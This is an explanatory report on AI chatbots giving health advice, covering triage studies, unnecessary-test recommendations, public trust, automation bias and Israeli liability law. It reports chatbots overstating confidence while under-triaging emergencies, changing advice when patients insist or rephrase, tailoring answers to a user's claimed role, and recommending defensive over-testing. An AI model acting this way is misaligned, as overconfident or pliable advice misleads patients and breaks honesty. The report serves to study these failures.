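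Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and Google relied on these self-reports. People who see a doctor and later answer a survey about it may describe their symptoms better than others do. But accuracy was similar, at 72.6%, in a separate panel of 1,509 Americans who weren't recruited through Fitbit.

Even with these limits, this is good evidence that some of the information lost in the Oxford trial can be recovered. The fix is also easy to make, since it mainly involves giving the same model different instructions. Users can try a version of it by asking a chatbot to question them before it answers.

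### Emergencies

A wrong diagnosis does little harm if the person still gets to a doctor in time, so errors about urgency matter more. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The following month, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York published a test in *Nature Medicine* of how well ChatGPT Health judges how urgently people need care.

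Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the team wrote 60 clinical vignettes and three physicians agreed on how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each vignette, for a total of 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and barriers such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

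The tool's suicide warnings, which were meant to direct people at high risk to an American crisis line, were also unreliable. They appeared more consistently for people at lower risk than for people who described how they intended to harm themselves.

OpenAI said in a news release that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That may be OpenAI's intent, but a person who asks the tool whether to go to hospital is still asking for triage.

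The exact under-triage figure, 51.6%, comes from only four of the 60 vignettes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Many vignettes allowed two levels of urgency, and only these four had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers, and 33 of those understated the urgency.

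Of those 33 errors, 28 were among the 32 asthma answers and 5 were among the 32 ketoacidosis answers (16%). Because the 51.6% comes from just these two illnesses, it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. With two different illnesses, it might have been 10% or 80%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the 60 vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health itself in Australia. The Mount Sinai team had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now), and forbidden it to ask questions. The Australian team kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of each case and the form of the answer.

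| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

The 50% may overstate the danger of free text, which is how people actually use a chatbot. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted each free-text reply into a letter. Every reply they scored too low was given a C, meaning a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although the replies typically told the patient to be seen that day. For one ketoacidosis case, they advised checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. A physician who audited two of the replies to these cases found both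 appropriate and safe.

That is only partly reassuring, because in the asthma case that gave only symptoms, the models mostly fell short of D in every format, including the original one. Mount Sinai's three physicians had chosen D, but the auditing physician doubted that it was the only acceptable answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Because the doctors disagreed, the case isn't a clear test of whether a chatbot is wrong.

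Across all the vignettes, the models were less accurate without measurements such as blood results or vital signs, which most people who type a symptom into a phone don't have. When the cases were in patients' wording and the models answered in free text, they were right 84.7% of the time with measurements and 72.6% with only symptoms and history. Without measurements, they also more often recommended too little care.

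In 60% of free-text replies, part of the advice depended on information the model didn't have, for example "go now if the tightness returns within four hours". Over a third of replies included a question for the patient. The user's next message might have settled the matter, but this test, like Mount Sinai's, ended after one reply. Such advice is sensible if the person reads to the end and checks, but someone who reads only the first line comes away with different advice.

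A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help in spotting its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers 112 written psychiatric cases. The researchers asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its decision. The chatbots rated it "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

### Too much care

ChatGPT Health overestimated urgency even more often than it underestimated it. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases in the Mount Sinai test. The tool did well on the two middle levels of urgency.

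Part of this pattern comes from the scale. Emergency care and staying at home are its two ends, so a mistake at either end can only move towards the middle. A tool that tends to choose "see a doctor soon" when unsure will do well on the middle levels and badly at both ends. Many users can tolerate that tendency, but it strains a health fund whose family doctors are already short of time if many people with colds are told to book an appointment.

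In October 2026, a team from the Israeli health fund Clalit and Ben-Gurion University published a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of how six leading AI models handle unnecessary tests and treatments. The team built hundreds of scenarios from the recommendations of Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against medical care that does patients little good.

*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6%. The errors were concentrated in areas where doctors disagree. The models recommended needless electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of answers about small thyroid nodules that a doctor had found by chance.

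Even a 5.4% error rate can lead to many unnecessary tests if most people who ask don't need one. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to have a test, and 100 of them need it. At the study's error rates, the chatbot would recommend the test to about 99 of those 100 and to about 49 of the other 900. About a third of the people advised to have the test wouldn't need it.

Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University warned that the rate of unnecessary recommendations on identical cases ranged from under 10% to 80%, depending on the model. Patients therefore can't learn much about the chatbot they use from an average over six models.

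The researchers also did not test how the models respond when a patient insists. Dean Ariel, the Clalit family doctor who led the study with Laban, told Ynet that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect a danger, but that people can still get them to change it. His example was a patient with two weeks of stomach pain who wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason. The examination involves sedation and can injure the bowel. A doctor who refuses has to deal with the patient's disappointment, but a patient using a chatbot can rephrase the question until the answer changes.

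Doctors at Rambam, a large public hospital in Haifa, have a less favourable impression. American Friends of Rambam's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* (2026) says that some patients arrive asking for extensive testing after consulting several AI systems. It adds that research at the Technion's medical faculty has shown that AI favours "defensive" recommendations, which call for many tests to avoid missing anything. The article gives no figures and doesn't identify the research, so it is much weaker evidence than the Clalit study.

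Both could still be right. Shahar Shelly, who heads neurology at Rambam, sees the patients who ask for scans, not those who stayed home on a chatbot's advice. The Clalit scenarios also stated the relevant facts clearly, whereas a worried person who types "headache for three weeks" gives a model much less reason to rule out a scan. The Choosing Wisely recommendations are public, so they were probably in the models' training data. Clalit also pays for its members' tests and benefits when they have fewer, although that doesn't make its results wrong.

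### Questions in Hebrew and Arabic

The Oxford trial and Mount Sinai's test were in English, and Mount Sinai still wants to study other languages. Their results may not carry over to Israelis who describe their symptoms in Hebrew or Arabic. Models learn from far more English text than Hebrew. Arabic speakers also often type the way they speak, and spoken Palestinian Arabic differs a good deal from the written Arabic of medical texts. A model may handle Hebrew and Arabic well, but a high score in English doesn't show that it does.

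## Do people trust AI health answers when they should?

Experiments suggest that people trust accurate AI health answers more than inaccurate ones, but many accept inaccurate ones too. Assuta's 56% figure is the share of people who trust AI in general. It doesn't measure which answers they believed, so it can't show whether Israelis' trust is high where AI is usually right and low where it is often wrong.

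In the invented example below, Dana and Yossi each ask a chatbot the same 100 questions. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and each of them accepts 56 of its answers.

| Invented numbers | Dana | Yossi |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 53 | 39 |
| Right answers rejected | 17 | 31 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 27 | 13 |

Dana's trust is fairly well calibrated. Yossi accepts right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so his trust has little to do with accuracy. He misjudges 48 answers, compared with Dana's 20. Someone who believed every answer would misjudge only 30, but would accept every wrong one. Whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one depends on the question, since rejecting good advice to go to hospital can do as much harm as accepting bad advice to stay at home.

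Accepting 56 of 100 answers would be too cautious if the chatbot were right 95 times, and too trusting if it were right 30 times. Chatbots' accuracy varies about that much from one use to another, so a sensible user would trust an explanation of a word in a scan report more than an assessment of chest pain.

### Rating answers without knowing the source

A study led by the MIT Media Lab, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an American website where physicians answer the public. A language model then wrote its own replies. Four physicians rated the model's replies, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

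About 300 members of the public took part in three experiments, roughly 100 in each. Each person read ten questions, each with one reply. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or AI had written the reply and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the second, people rated replies without knowing the source.

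| Reply | Share who called it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI replies about as much as the doctors' replies, since chance could explain the difference between 4.06 and 3.85.

But a "low accuracy" reply wasn't necessarily wrong. A reply got that label if one physician called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that they were rating AI, which may have lowered their ratings. Six other physicians, who rated the replies without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's replies and the doctors'.

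The doctors' replies were also easy to improve on, because they were short forum posts and some were hard to follow. People found the AI's replies easier to understand. The participants weren't ill, and most were between 18 and 49.

The model was GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models, because those also make things up. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

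A later experiment found much better judgement. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot replies about five common health problems. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% thought the same of an inaccurate one. Age, health literacy and earlier use of chatbots made no clear difference.

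Some errors were easier to notice than others. Only 11% accepted a reply that told a person with recurring heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, but 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. An AI tool had written the inaccurate replies on request, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which replies were accurate. A chatbot's unintended mistakes are probably more like the eye-strain reply, which sounds reasonable.

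People seem to judge medical advice partly by whether it matches what they expect. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read advice about lowering cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Some read expected advice, such as going to an emergency department for chest discomfort. Others read surprising advice that the researchers considered accurate, such as treating acid reflux when the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the expected advice 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for cholesterol.

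Common sense helps people catch absurd chatbot answers, but it gives little protection against wrong answers that sound right. For example, a 68-year-old man with low haemoglobin would probably think advice to eat more iron was sensible, even if the cause was a bleeding tumour.

### What a label changes

In the third MIT experiment, the researchers randomly told people that the replies came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor with AI's help, regardless of who had written them. The labels mostly had little effect, although people trusted the high-accuracy AI replies more when they believed a doctor had written them. The "doctor" label didn't clearly raise trust in the low-accuracy ones.

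Landrum and colleagues found a clearer preference for humans. Participants rated the credibility of the same advice at 3.53 when it was attributed to a nurse, 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 3.13 when it was attributed to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, so the claim of medical training didn't make the AI more credible.

A German experiment found that naming ChatGPT as the author of a nutrition text had no clear effect on how much people trusted the text. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults one of three short texts about nutrition. ChatGPT had written all three, and a nutrition scientist had checked them. Half the participants saw a note under the text naming ChatGPT as the author. They rated the text's trustworthiness 5.21 out of 7, compared with 5.38 among people who saw no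 note, a difference that chance could explain.

Many people had missed the note. Only 41.5% of those shown it remembered that the text had named a source, and 35% correctly recalled that the source was AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice it. Landrum and colleagues, by contrast, removed anyone who couldn't identify the source, so everyone in their results had noticed it. They also compared AI with a nurse, while the German team compared AI with no named source.

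The German texts were accurate and deserved their high ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people reject bad advice. Readers can't use a label that says only "AI" to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, so at best it makes them a little more careful with both.

### Why users trust AI more than non-users

Angus Reid Forum USA reported on an American survey by the market research firm Reach3 Insights and its partner Rival Technologies. In the survey, 88% of people who use AI for health trusted it, compared with 38% of non-users. Only about 146 respondents were users, but a 50-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Across all respondents, trust had fallen from 52% in 2024 to 44%.

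Experience may build trust. Chatbots usually reply quickly and clearly, and someone who has had ten useful answers will expect the next one to be useful too. But patients often can't tell whether an answer was right. If a chatbot recommends a cream for a rash that would have cleared up anyway, the user will probably credit the chatbot and trust it more, without getting better at judging which answers to trust.

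Alternatively, people who are already trusting may be more likely to start using AI. Someone who expects AI to be wrong has little reason to ask it about a lump. Landrum and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI rated all the sources, including the human nurse, as more competent, which suggests that they may be more trusting in general. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, people who had used a chatbot for medical advice trusted the replies no more than people who hadn't.

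The gap would widen further through a third process, in which people try AI, get a bad answer and give up. They would count as non-users, because the 88% describes current users. All three processes probably play a part. To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first used AI for their health.

None of this shows that the users' trust is misplaced. They may have learned which questions AI handles well. But the survey asked about trust in general, so, like Assuta's, it can't show whether they trust AI more on those questions.

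### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. The idea is older than chatbots, and even experts are prone to the bias. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers, before they worked through six written cases with the option of consulting an AI.

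The researchers planted errors in three of the six AI suggestions given to half the physicians. One patient had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited muscle test results that the physicians had never been given. Physicians given the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If those averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only three, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on those three by about 23 points on average.

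Bihorac also describes a larger American study, in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI.

Patients know less medicine than these doctors, so they are less able to check an answer. A chatbot may also be more persuasive than a warning light or a risk score. It writes fluently, and the MIT participants found its replies easier to understand than the doctors'. It gives reasons, and a user may check that they sound logical but forget to check that the facts are true. It can draw on earlier conversations, which may make it seem like a doctor who knows the patient. It will also go over the same point as often as the user likes, and five similar answers can feel like five opinions, although they all come from the same model. These explanations are plausible, but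 the experiments described here used single replies or short conversations and didn't test months of personal use.

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, an Israeli researcher who has spent years studying algorithmic bias and reliance on technology, noticed some of this in herself. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *ChatGPT Was on My Medical Team*, published in October 2026, she describes deciding whether to have her ovaries removed. It wasn't clear that anything was wrong with them, and her latest ultrasound looked slightly less concerning than the one before. Her sister, a senior physician in another field, and one of Israel's leading gynaecologists thought surgery was necessary.

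The night after she spoke to them, she asked ChatGPT. It went through her test results repeatedly and answered the same question for the fifth time without impatience. Its answer also differed from her sister's, and she felt lost. The next morning she consulted her family doctor, who had known her for years, and she eventually chose surgery.

She calls this a "marketplace of trust", in which each adviser has a "trust coefficient" made up of expertise, familiarity, past experience, intimacy, availability and perceived interests. Only some of these have much to do with whether the adviser is right. For example, ChatGPT is always available and had become familiar after several years, but neither makes it better at reading an ultrasound.

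Shwartz Altshuler went against ChatGPT's advice, so she did not give in to automation bias. She is far better prepared than most patients to notice ChatGPT's influence. Her account can't show whose advice was best, because no one can know what would have happened without the preventive operation.

### When a second source helps

Doctors make mistakes too, and a chatbot can prompt a patient to question their advice. In December 2026 Walla reported on an Israeli man whom doctors had sent home. ChatGPT raised the possibility of a blood clot, and doctors at Rambam later found one. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* retells a Reddit post by a man whose wife developed a fever after the removal of a cyst. Her doctor had said the cyst wasn't infected, so she wanted to wait, but ChatGPT told them to go to an emergency department at once. She had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction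 to infection, and was stable after treatment.

Patients rescued by a chatbot's advice make the news, but patients who go to hospital on its advice and turn out to be well rarely do. In another invented example, suppose doctors miss something serious in 20 of 1,000 patients. A chatbot flags a possible mistake in 15 of those cases, but also in 100 of the 980 cases where the doctors were right. Only 13% of its warnings would be justified. Acting on them could still be worthwhile, because a second examination does far less harm than an untreated clot.

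That holds only if the patient gets another examination after the chatbot objects. In all three accounts, the patient went to a doctor after the chatbot disagreed. The risk is greater for people who would rather not see a doctor. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less trustworthy. The links were weak, and sceptics didn't rate ChatGPT any higher. But if the pattern holds outside the experiment, some of the people most inclined to believe medical AI are also the least likely to have a doctor check what it tells them.

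Too little trust is also a problem. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* covers a study in *Nature Health* in which people reported the symptoms of a fictional medical problem. Those who believed they were dealing with AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were dealing with a doctor. A chatbot that receives a poorer description will probably give a poorer answer, which would then seem to justify the distrust.

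### Attempts to improve calibration

AI tools usually warn users with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that line or one of four sets of cards that explained the risks with example conversations. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones did, and adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference.

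The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that chance could explain. But people who already understood AI better were more confident if they had seen the cards, while those who understood it less mainly lost trust.

People's lower trust may mean that the cards taught them to reject wrong answers, or to reject more answers of every kind. The results don't show which, because all the participants saw the same five chatbot conversations and the researchers didn't ask them to separate good answers from bad ones.

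Tentative wording seems to have little effect. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident each reply sounded, and the tentative replies averaged 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the confident ones. Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from about half to nine-tenths for replies with a disclaimer, and from about four-tenths to nine-tenths for those without. This was a weak test, because the replies also differed in other ways.

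According to Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier research, explicit statements of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance on AI, but only if the stated confidence matches the AI's real accuracy. In the study of psychiatric triage, chatbots reported high confidence every time they under-triaged an emergency. Explanations work less well, because they often make people rely on AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the American study of respiratory failure, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

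The case for cited sources rests mostly on common sense. Zhou's team didn't test them, and neither did Denecke and Gabarron, although some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants asked for links to reliable information. A link helps only if the source supports the answer and the user opens it. In the Neaman Institute's survey, only about 38% compared AI's answers with other sources.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by committing to their own judgement first. Zhou and colleagues report that such methods can reduce over-reliance, though the effect varies between tasks and users. Most of that research used tasks with a clear right answer, which patients' questions often lack.

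Shahar Shelly of Rambam suggested something similar for doctors at a conference that Ynet covered in October 2026. He fears that doctors could gradually lose their ability to think without AI, so he proposed designing hospital systems to leave one step of each decision for them to complete. He did not report a trial of this idea. A chatbot could likewise ask users what they think is wrong and what they plan to do before it answers, but some would probably switch to one that answers straight away.

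## Who is responsible in Israel when AI health advice is wrong?

In Israel, a patient who acts on wrong AI advice probably has a better claim against a doctor who missed the mistake than against the company that made the chatbot. Israel appears to have no law specifically on health advice from general chatbots and no court ruling on such a case, so judges would have to rely on older laws about negligence, products, medical devices and patients' rights.

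An invented case shows how those laws might apply. Avner is 68. In March his health fund posts a routine blood test to his online account, with a haemoglobin of 11.6 marked as low. He pastes the result into ChatGPT, which tells him he is probably short of iron and should eat more red meat and lentils. Reassured, he does nothing else. In September he tells his family doctor he is tired, and the doctor prescribes iron tablets without looking for bleeding. The following January, another doctor finds a bowel tumour that has spread to nearby lymph nodes.

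### The company that made the chatbot

Medical devices need Health Ministry approval in Israel, and software can be a medical device. Whether a program counts depends largely on what its maker sells it for. A program that looks for bleeding on brain scans has a medical purpose. ChatGPT has many uses, from recipes to computer code, and OpenAI says that even its health version isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. The ministry doesn't appear to have classed any general chatbot as a medical device. A company can therefore avoid the device rules by disclaiming a medical purpose, even if many customers use its product for medical purposes.

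The Physicians' Ordinance reserves the practice of medicine for licensed doctors. But it was written with people in mind, and nobody seems to have tested whether it applies to a chatbot's maker.

Avner could still sue OpenAI. In a negligence claim, he would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness harmed him. The Defective Products Liability Law of 1980 looks more promising, because a manufacturer can be liable under it for bodily injury even if it wasn't careless. Inadequate warnings alone can make a product defective. But the law was written when products were physical goods, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI would also point to its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and could argue that the answer was reasonable for most people with that result.

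Avner could probably bring the case in Israel. In 2018, Israel's Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause in Facebook's terms of use that required Israeli users to sue in a Californian court. But it upheld the clause that applied Californian law to the contract, so an Israeli judge might have to apply foreign law to part of his claim.

Avner should save the conversation, because without it a court would have only the patient's memory. The doctors who treated the American man with bromide poisoning never saw what ChatGPT had told him.

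### The health fund and the family doctor

The fund isn't responsible for what ChatGPT wrote, but it may be responsible if nobody followed up on the blood test. A doctor who orders a test is normally expected to look at the result. If nobody contacted Avner about his low haemoglobin for six months, he could argue that the fund or the doctor was negligent, whatever he had read in the meantime. The fund might reply that he could see the result himself and knew it was marked as low.

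His strongest claim concerns the September visit. The doctor knew his age and sex and had the result on file, and a low iron level in a man of 68 is normally a reason to look for bleeding. A court would ask what a reasonable family doctor would have done, and the fact that ChatGPT had made the same mistake earlier wouldn't help the doctor much.

The medical profession's rules support this view. The Israeli Medical Association's *Rules of Ethics for the Use of AI in Medicine* (2026) place final responsibility for a clinical decision on the doctor, who can't shift it to a machine. When both the doctor and the patient use AI, the doctor must mediate between the tools and the patient and explain the information clearly. The rules don't mention cases where only the patient has used AI, but it would be odd if the doctor then had less to explain. These are ethical rules, not law, but a court could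 consult them when deciding what a reasonable doctor does.

One of the rules could encourage doctors to follow AI. If a tool has become a professional standard and a doctor departs from its recommendation, the association advises the doctor to record the reasons in the patient's file. It doesn't ask this of doctors who follow the tool, so a cautious doctor might find it easier to agree with the tool. ChatGPT isn't a professional standard, so the rule wouldn't have affected Avner's doctor, but it could matter for tools that hospitals and health funds adopt.

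The association's ethics bureau published the rules on April 15, 2026, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, which expects them to influence how companies design medical AI and how hospitals buy it. The Israeli nurses' ethics bureau issued its own position on AI in June 2026, which also emphasises human supervision. In another position paper that year, the medical association warned against letting AI become a "hidden doctor" that makes decisions in place of the person treating the patient, according to The Jerusalem Post.

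Avner's doctor may also have asked a chatbot. The association's rules require doctors to tell patients when they know AI has substantially affected a diagnosis or treatment. The Patient's Rights Law of 1996 requires doctors to give patients the information they need for informed consent. Yosef Walfish, who chairs the ethics bureau, has said that doctors' duty to explain their decisions comes from this law. But a patient may be unable to find out what the doctor looked up on a phone.

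In June 2026 the Health Ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers connected to government hospitals' networks, mainly because it feared cyberattacks and leaks of information. In *The Health Ministry Blocked AI in Hospitals* (2026), Hadar writes that doctors can still use these tools on their own phones and laptops. One hospital doctor told her that he takes his laptop everywhere for this reason, though he doesn't use AI for diagnosis. Shahar Shelly of Rambam said the block closes one route for attackers but doesn't stop staff from leaking sensitive information or fully address the clinical risk.

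### How much Avner might recover

Avner would need a medical expert to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. Israeli courts can compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose his chance of a cure was 85% in March and 65% by January, and that a court values his full loss at 2 million shekels. The delay reduced his chance by 20 percentage points, so he would be owed 20% of that sum, or 400,000 shekels. If the court held him a quarter to blame for relying on a chatbot, he would receive 300,000.

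The court might also have to divide the delay, because the first six months followed ChatGPT's answer and the next four followed the doctor's. An expert would have to estimate when the tumour spread, which often can't be done with any precision. If it had already spread by September, the doctor's mistake may have done little extra harm, and Avner's best claim would be worth much less.

### What privacy law adds

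The Privacy Protection Law covers how Avner's information is used, not the quality of the advice. Amendment 13, in force since August 14, 2025, classified health information as especially sensitive data and gave the Privacy Protection Authority power to impose large fines. For some violations, a court can award up to 10,000 shekels without proof of harm.

Avner chose to share his own result, so he couldn't complain merely because OpenAI received it. He might have a complaint if the company used it for something he hadn't been told about, although Israeli law may be difficult to enforce against a company abroad. A doctor who pasted Avner's file into a public chatbot without permission would be in a worse position, because doctors also have a duty of confidentiality. These privacy complaints would not compensate Avner for the late diagnosis.

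### What the Knesset heard

Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, have discussed medical AI in the Health Committee at least twice. *Protocol No. 288 of the Health Committee* (2025) records a hearing on January 13, 2025. Liron Zohar, deputy head of the Health Ministry's technology division, told members that writing rules while the technology keeps changing was like sailing a ship while building it. She said the ministry had published principles on AI, which it calls a "breathing document" because it expects to revise them. She also said apps that give patients initial medical advice were a growing field in Israel. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and all four health funds sent representatives, but the record lists nobody from OpenAI.

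The other hearing was about doctors' use of AI. Ynetnews' *Doctors are using AI, but data is lacking* places it on a Tuesday, so it wasn't the January 13 session. It probably took place before mid-2025, because the request that led to it went to Uriel Buso, who left the Health Ministry that July. The medical association was still drafting its ethical rules at the time. The officials' statements may therefore be well out of date.

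Zohar told this hearing that the ministry had no dedicated budget for AI and knew of no adverse events caused by doctors' use of it, though she said such cases might exist. Yossi Erblich, who chairs the patients' charity Lema'anchem and had asked for the discussion, cited several incidents in which he said improper use of AI had endangered patients' lives.

The ministry's statement is weak evidence that AI is safe. Neither the ministry nor the health funds had data on how often doctors used AI, and a hospital can report an AI mistake only if someone knows AI was involved. The statement also didn't cover patients who use chatbots at home, and in a case like Avner's, the file would probably record a late diagnosis without mentioning ChatGPT.

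The health funds and the medical association warned the committee against too much regulation. Lilach Tzuler of Clalit said doctors had used Google critically before ChatGPT existed and needed freedom to explore the new tools. Adam Arutz of Leumit wanted some regulation but feared that too much would block progress. He also warned that over-reliance on AI could lead to professional errors. The objections to heavy regulation are reasonable for doctors, who have training, a licence to lose and usually insurance, but they apply less well to patients, who have none of these.

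Gadi Neuman of Lema'anchem warned that without regulation, courts might have to decide whether a doctor's use of AI was justified. Ron Katz, who was chairing the committee, asked the ministry to survey doctors anonymously about their use of AI and whether they told patients. He also asked it to set up a team with the medical association and the nurses' union to write guidelines. The two professions have since published their own rules, but it is unclear whether the ministry ran the survey.

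### What the health funds offer instead

Israeli health funds have their own AI services, but the best-known ones do different jobs from ChatGPT. Meuhedet's assistant, Noach, helps members find things in the fund's app. They can ask it for a sick note, a nearby clinic or a place to get vaccinated before a trip to India. In a promotional article in The Jerusalem Post, Meuhedet said the assistant would soon also handle the question "What do the results of the blood test I did last week mean?" It isn't clear whether the fund has added this.

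That feature would change Avner's legal position a good deal. If Meuhedet's own assistant had told him to eat more lentils, he could sue an Israeli organisation that already owed him care and had his medical file. The fund would struggle to argue that its assistant wasn't meant for medical use, so it has more to lose than OpenAI from bad answers, which may be one reason to start with sick notes. Its assistant might also give better answers, because the fund knows a member's age, medicines and earlier results.

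Clalit's main system advises doctors. Ran Balicer, the fund's head of innovation, says in Calcalist's *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it* (2026) that family doctors adopt 200,000 AI-based recommendations a month, or roughly one for every 25 of Clalit's about 5 million members. In Balicer's example, a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys have worsened. Overnight, the system detects that the patient's diabetes medicine is no longer suitable and suggests that the doctor invite the patient in to change it.

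A similar system might have helped Avner by alerting his doctor to the low haemoglobin in March. The doctor would also clearly be responsible, because the doctor decides whether to accept each recommendation. But Balicer's figure counts only the recommendations that doctors accepted, so it doesn't show how many they rejected or how many of the accepted ones were right.

Balicer also says that a language model may advise against a CT scan if the user claims to work for an insurance company, but recommend it if the user claims to be the treating doctor. This problem could affect any health fund's chatbot, because a fund both treats its members and pays for their scans. Members would want to know which of those interests the chatbot had been set up to serve.

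Israelis may be able to use ChatGPT Health as well. When it launched, OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, but not in Israel. Only users in the United States could connect their medical records, so an Israeli would have had to upload documents by hand. Availability may have changed since. In any case, Israelis can ask the ordinary version of ChatGPT the same questions.

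### Will a clinician always decide?

Israeli health leaders disagree about how long a human will mediate between AI and the patient. On December 3, 2026, Ynet published *A Simulation of Compassion*, an account of a panel Balicer moderated. The article is sponsored content from the organisation Reboot, and Balicer is the scientific director of Reboot's forum. He also runs innovation at a health fund that develops medical AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject. His forecast may still be right.

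Dudi Zeltser, who heads research and development at Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv, told the panel that clinicians always make the final decision and that AI tools are only advisers "for now". (He is not the Dan Zeltzer who led the K Health study.) He thought blocking the tools was useless because everyone would use them anyway, so his hospital runs courses for doctors and nurses. Balicer replied that AI wouldn't remain an adviser for long. He expects that within two or three years autonomous systems will talk to patients and give them recommendations.

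Zeltser and Balicer may disagree less than it seems. Zeltser was describing his hospital today, and his "for now" allows for change. Balicer's forecast has in one sense already come true, since ChatGPT talks to patients and gives them recommendations without a doctor. It would be new for a hospital or health fund to run the system and take responsibility for its advice.

Other senior doctors worry more about clinicians who decide in name only. At a Ynet health conference in November 2026, speakers warned that doctors could become rubber stamps for AI and that trainees could lose their skills. Hadar's *Interpret It Yourselves First, Then Turn to AI* (2026) is named after an instruction to doctors meant to prevent this. Avi Tzur of Sheba Medical Center, a large hospital near Tel Aviv, said AI was already deeply embedded in doctors' work and that Sheba had set up its own procedures for introducing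 new tools. If doctors approve almost everything a system suggests, it may be unfair to hold them solely responsible.

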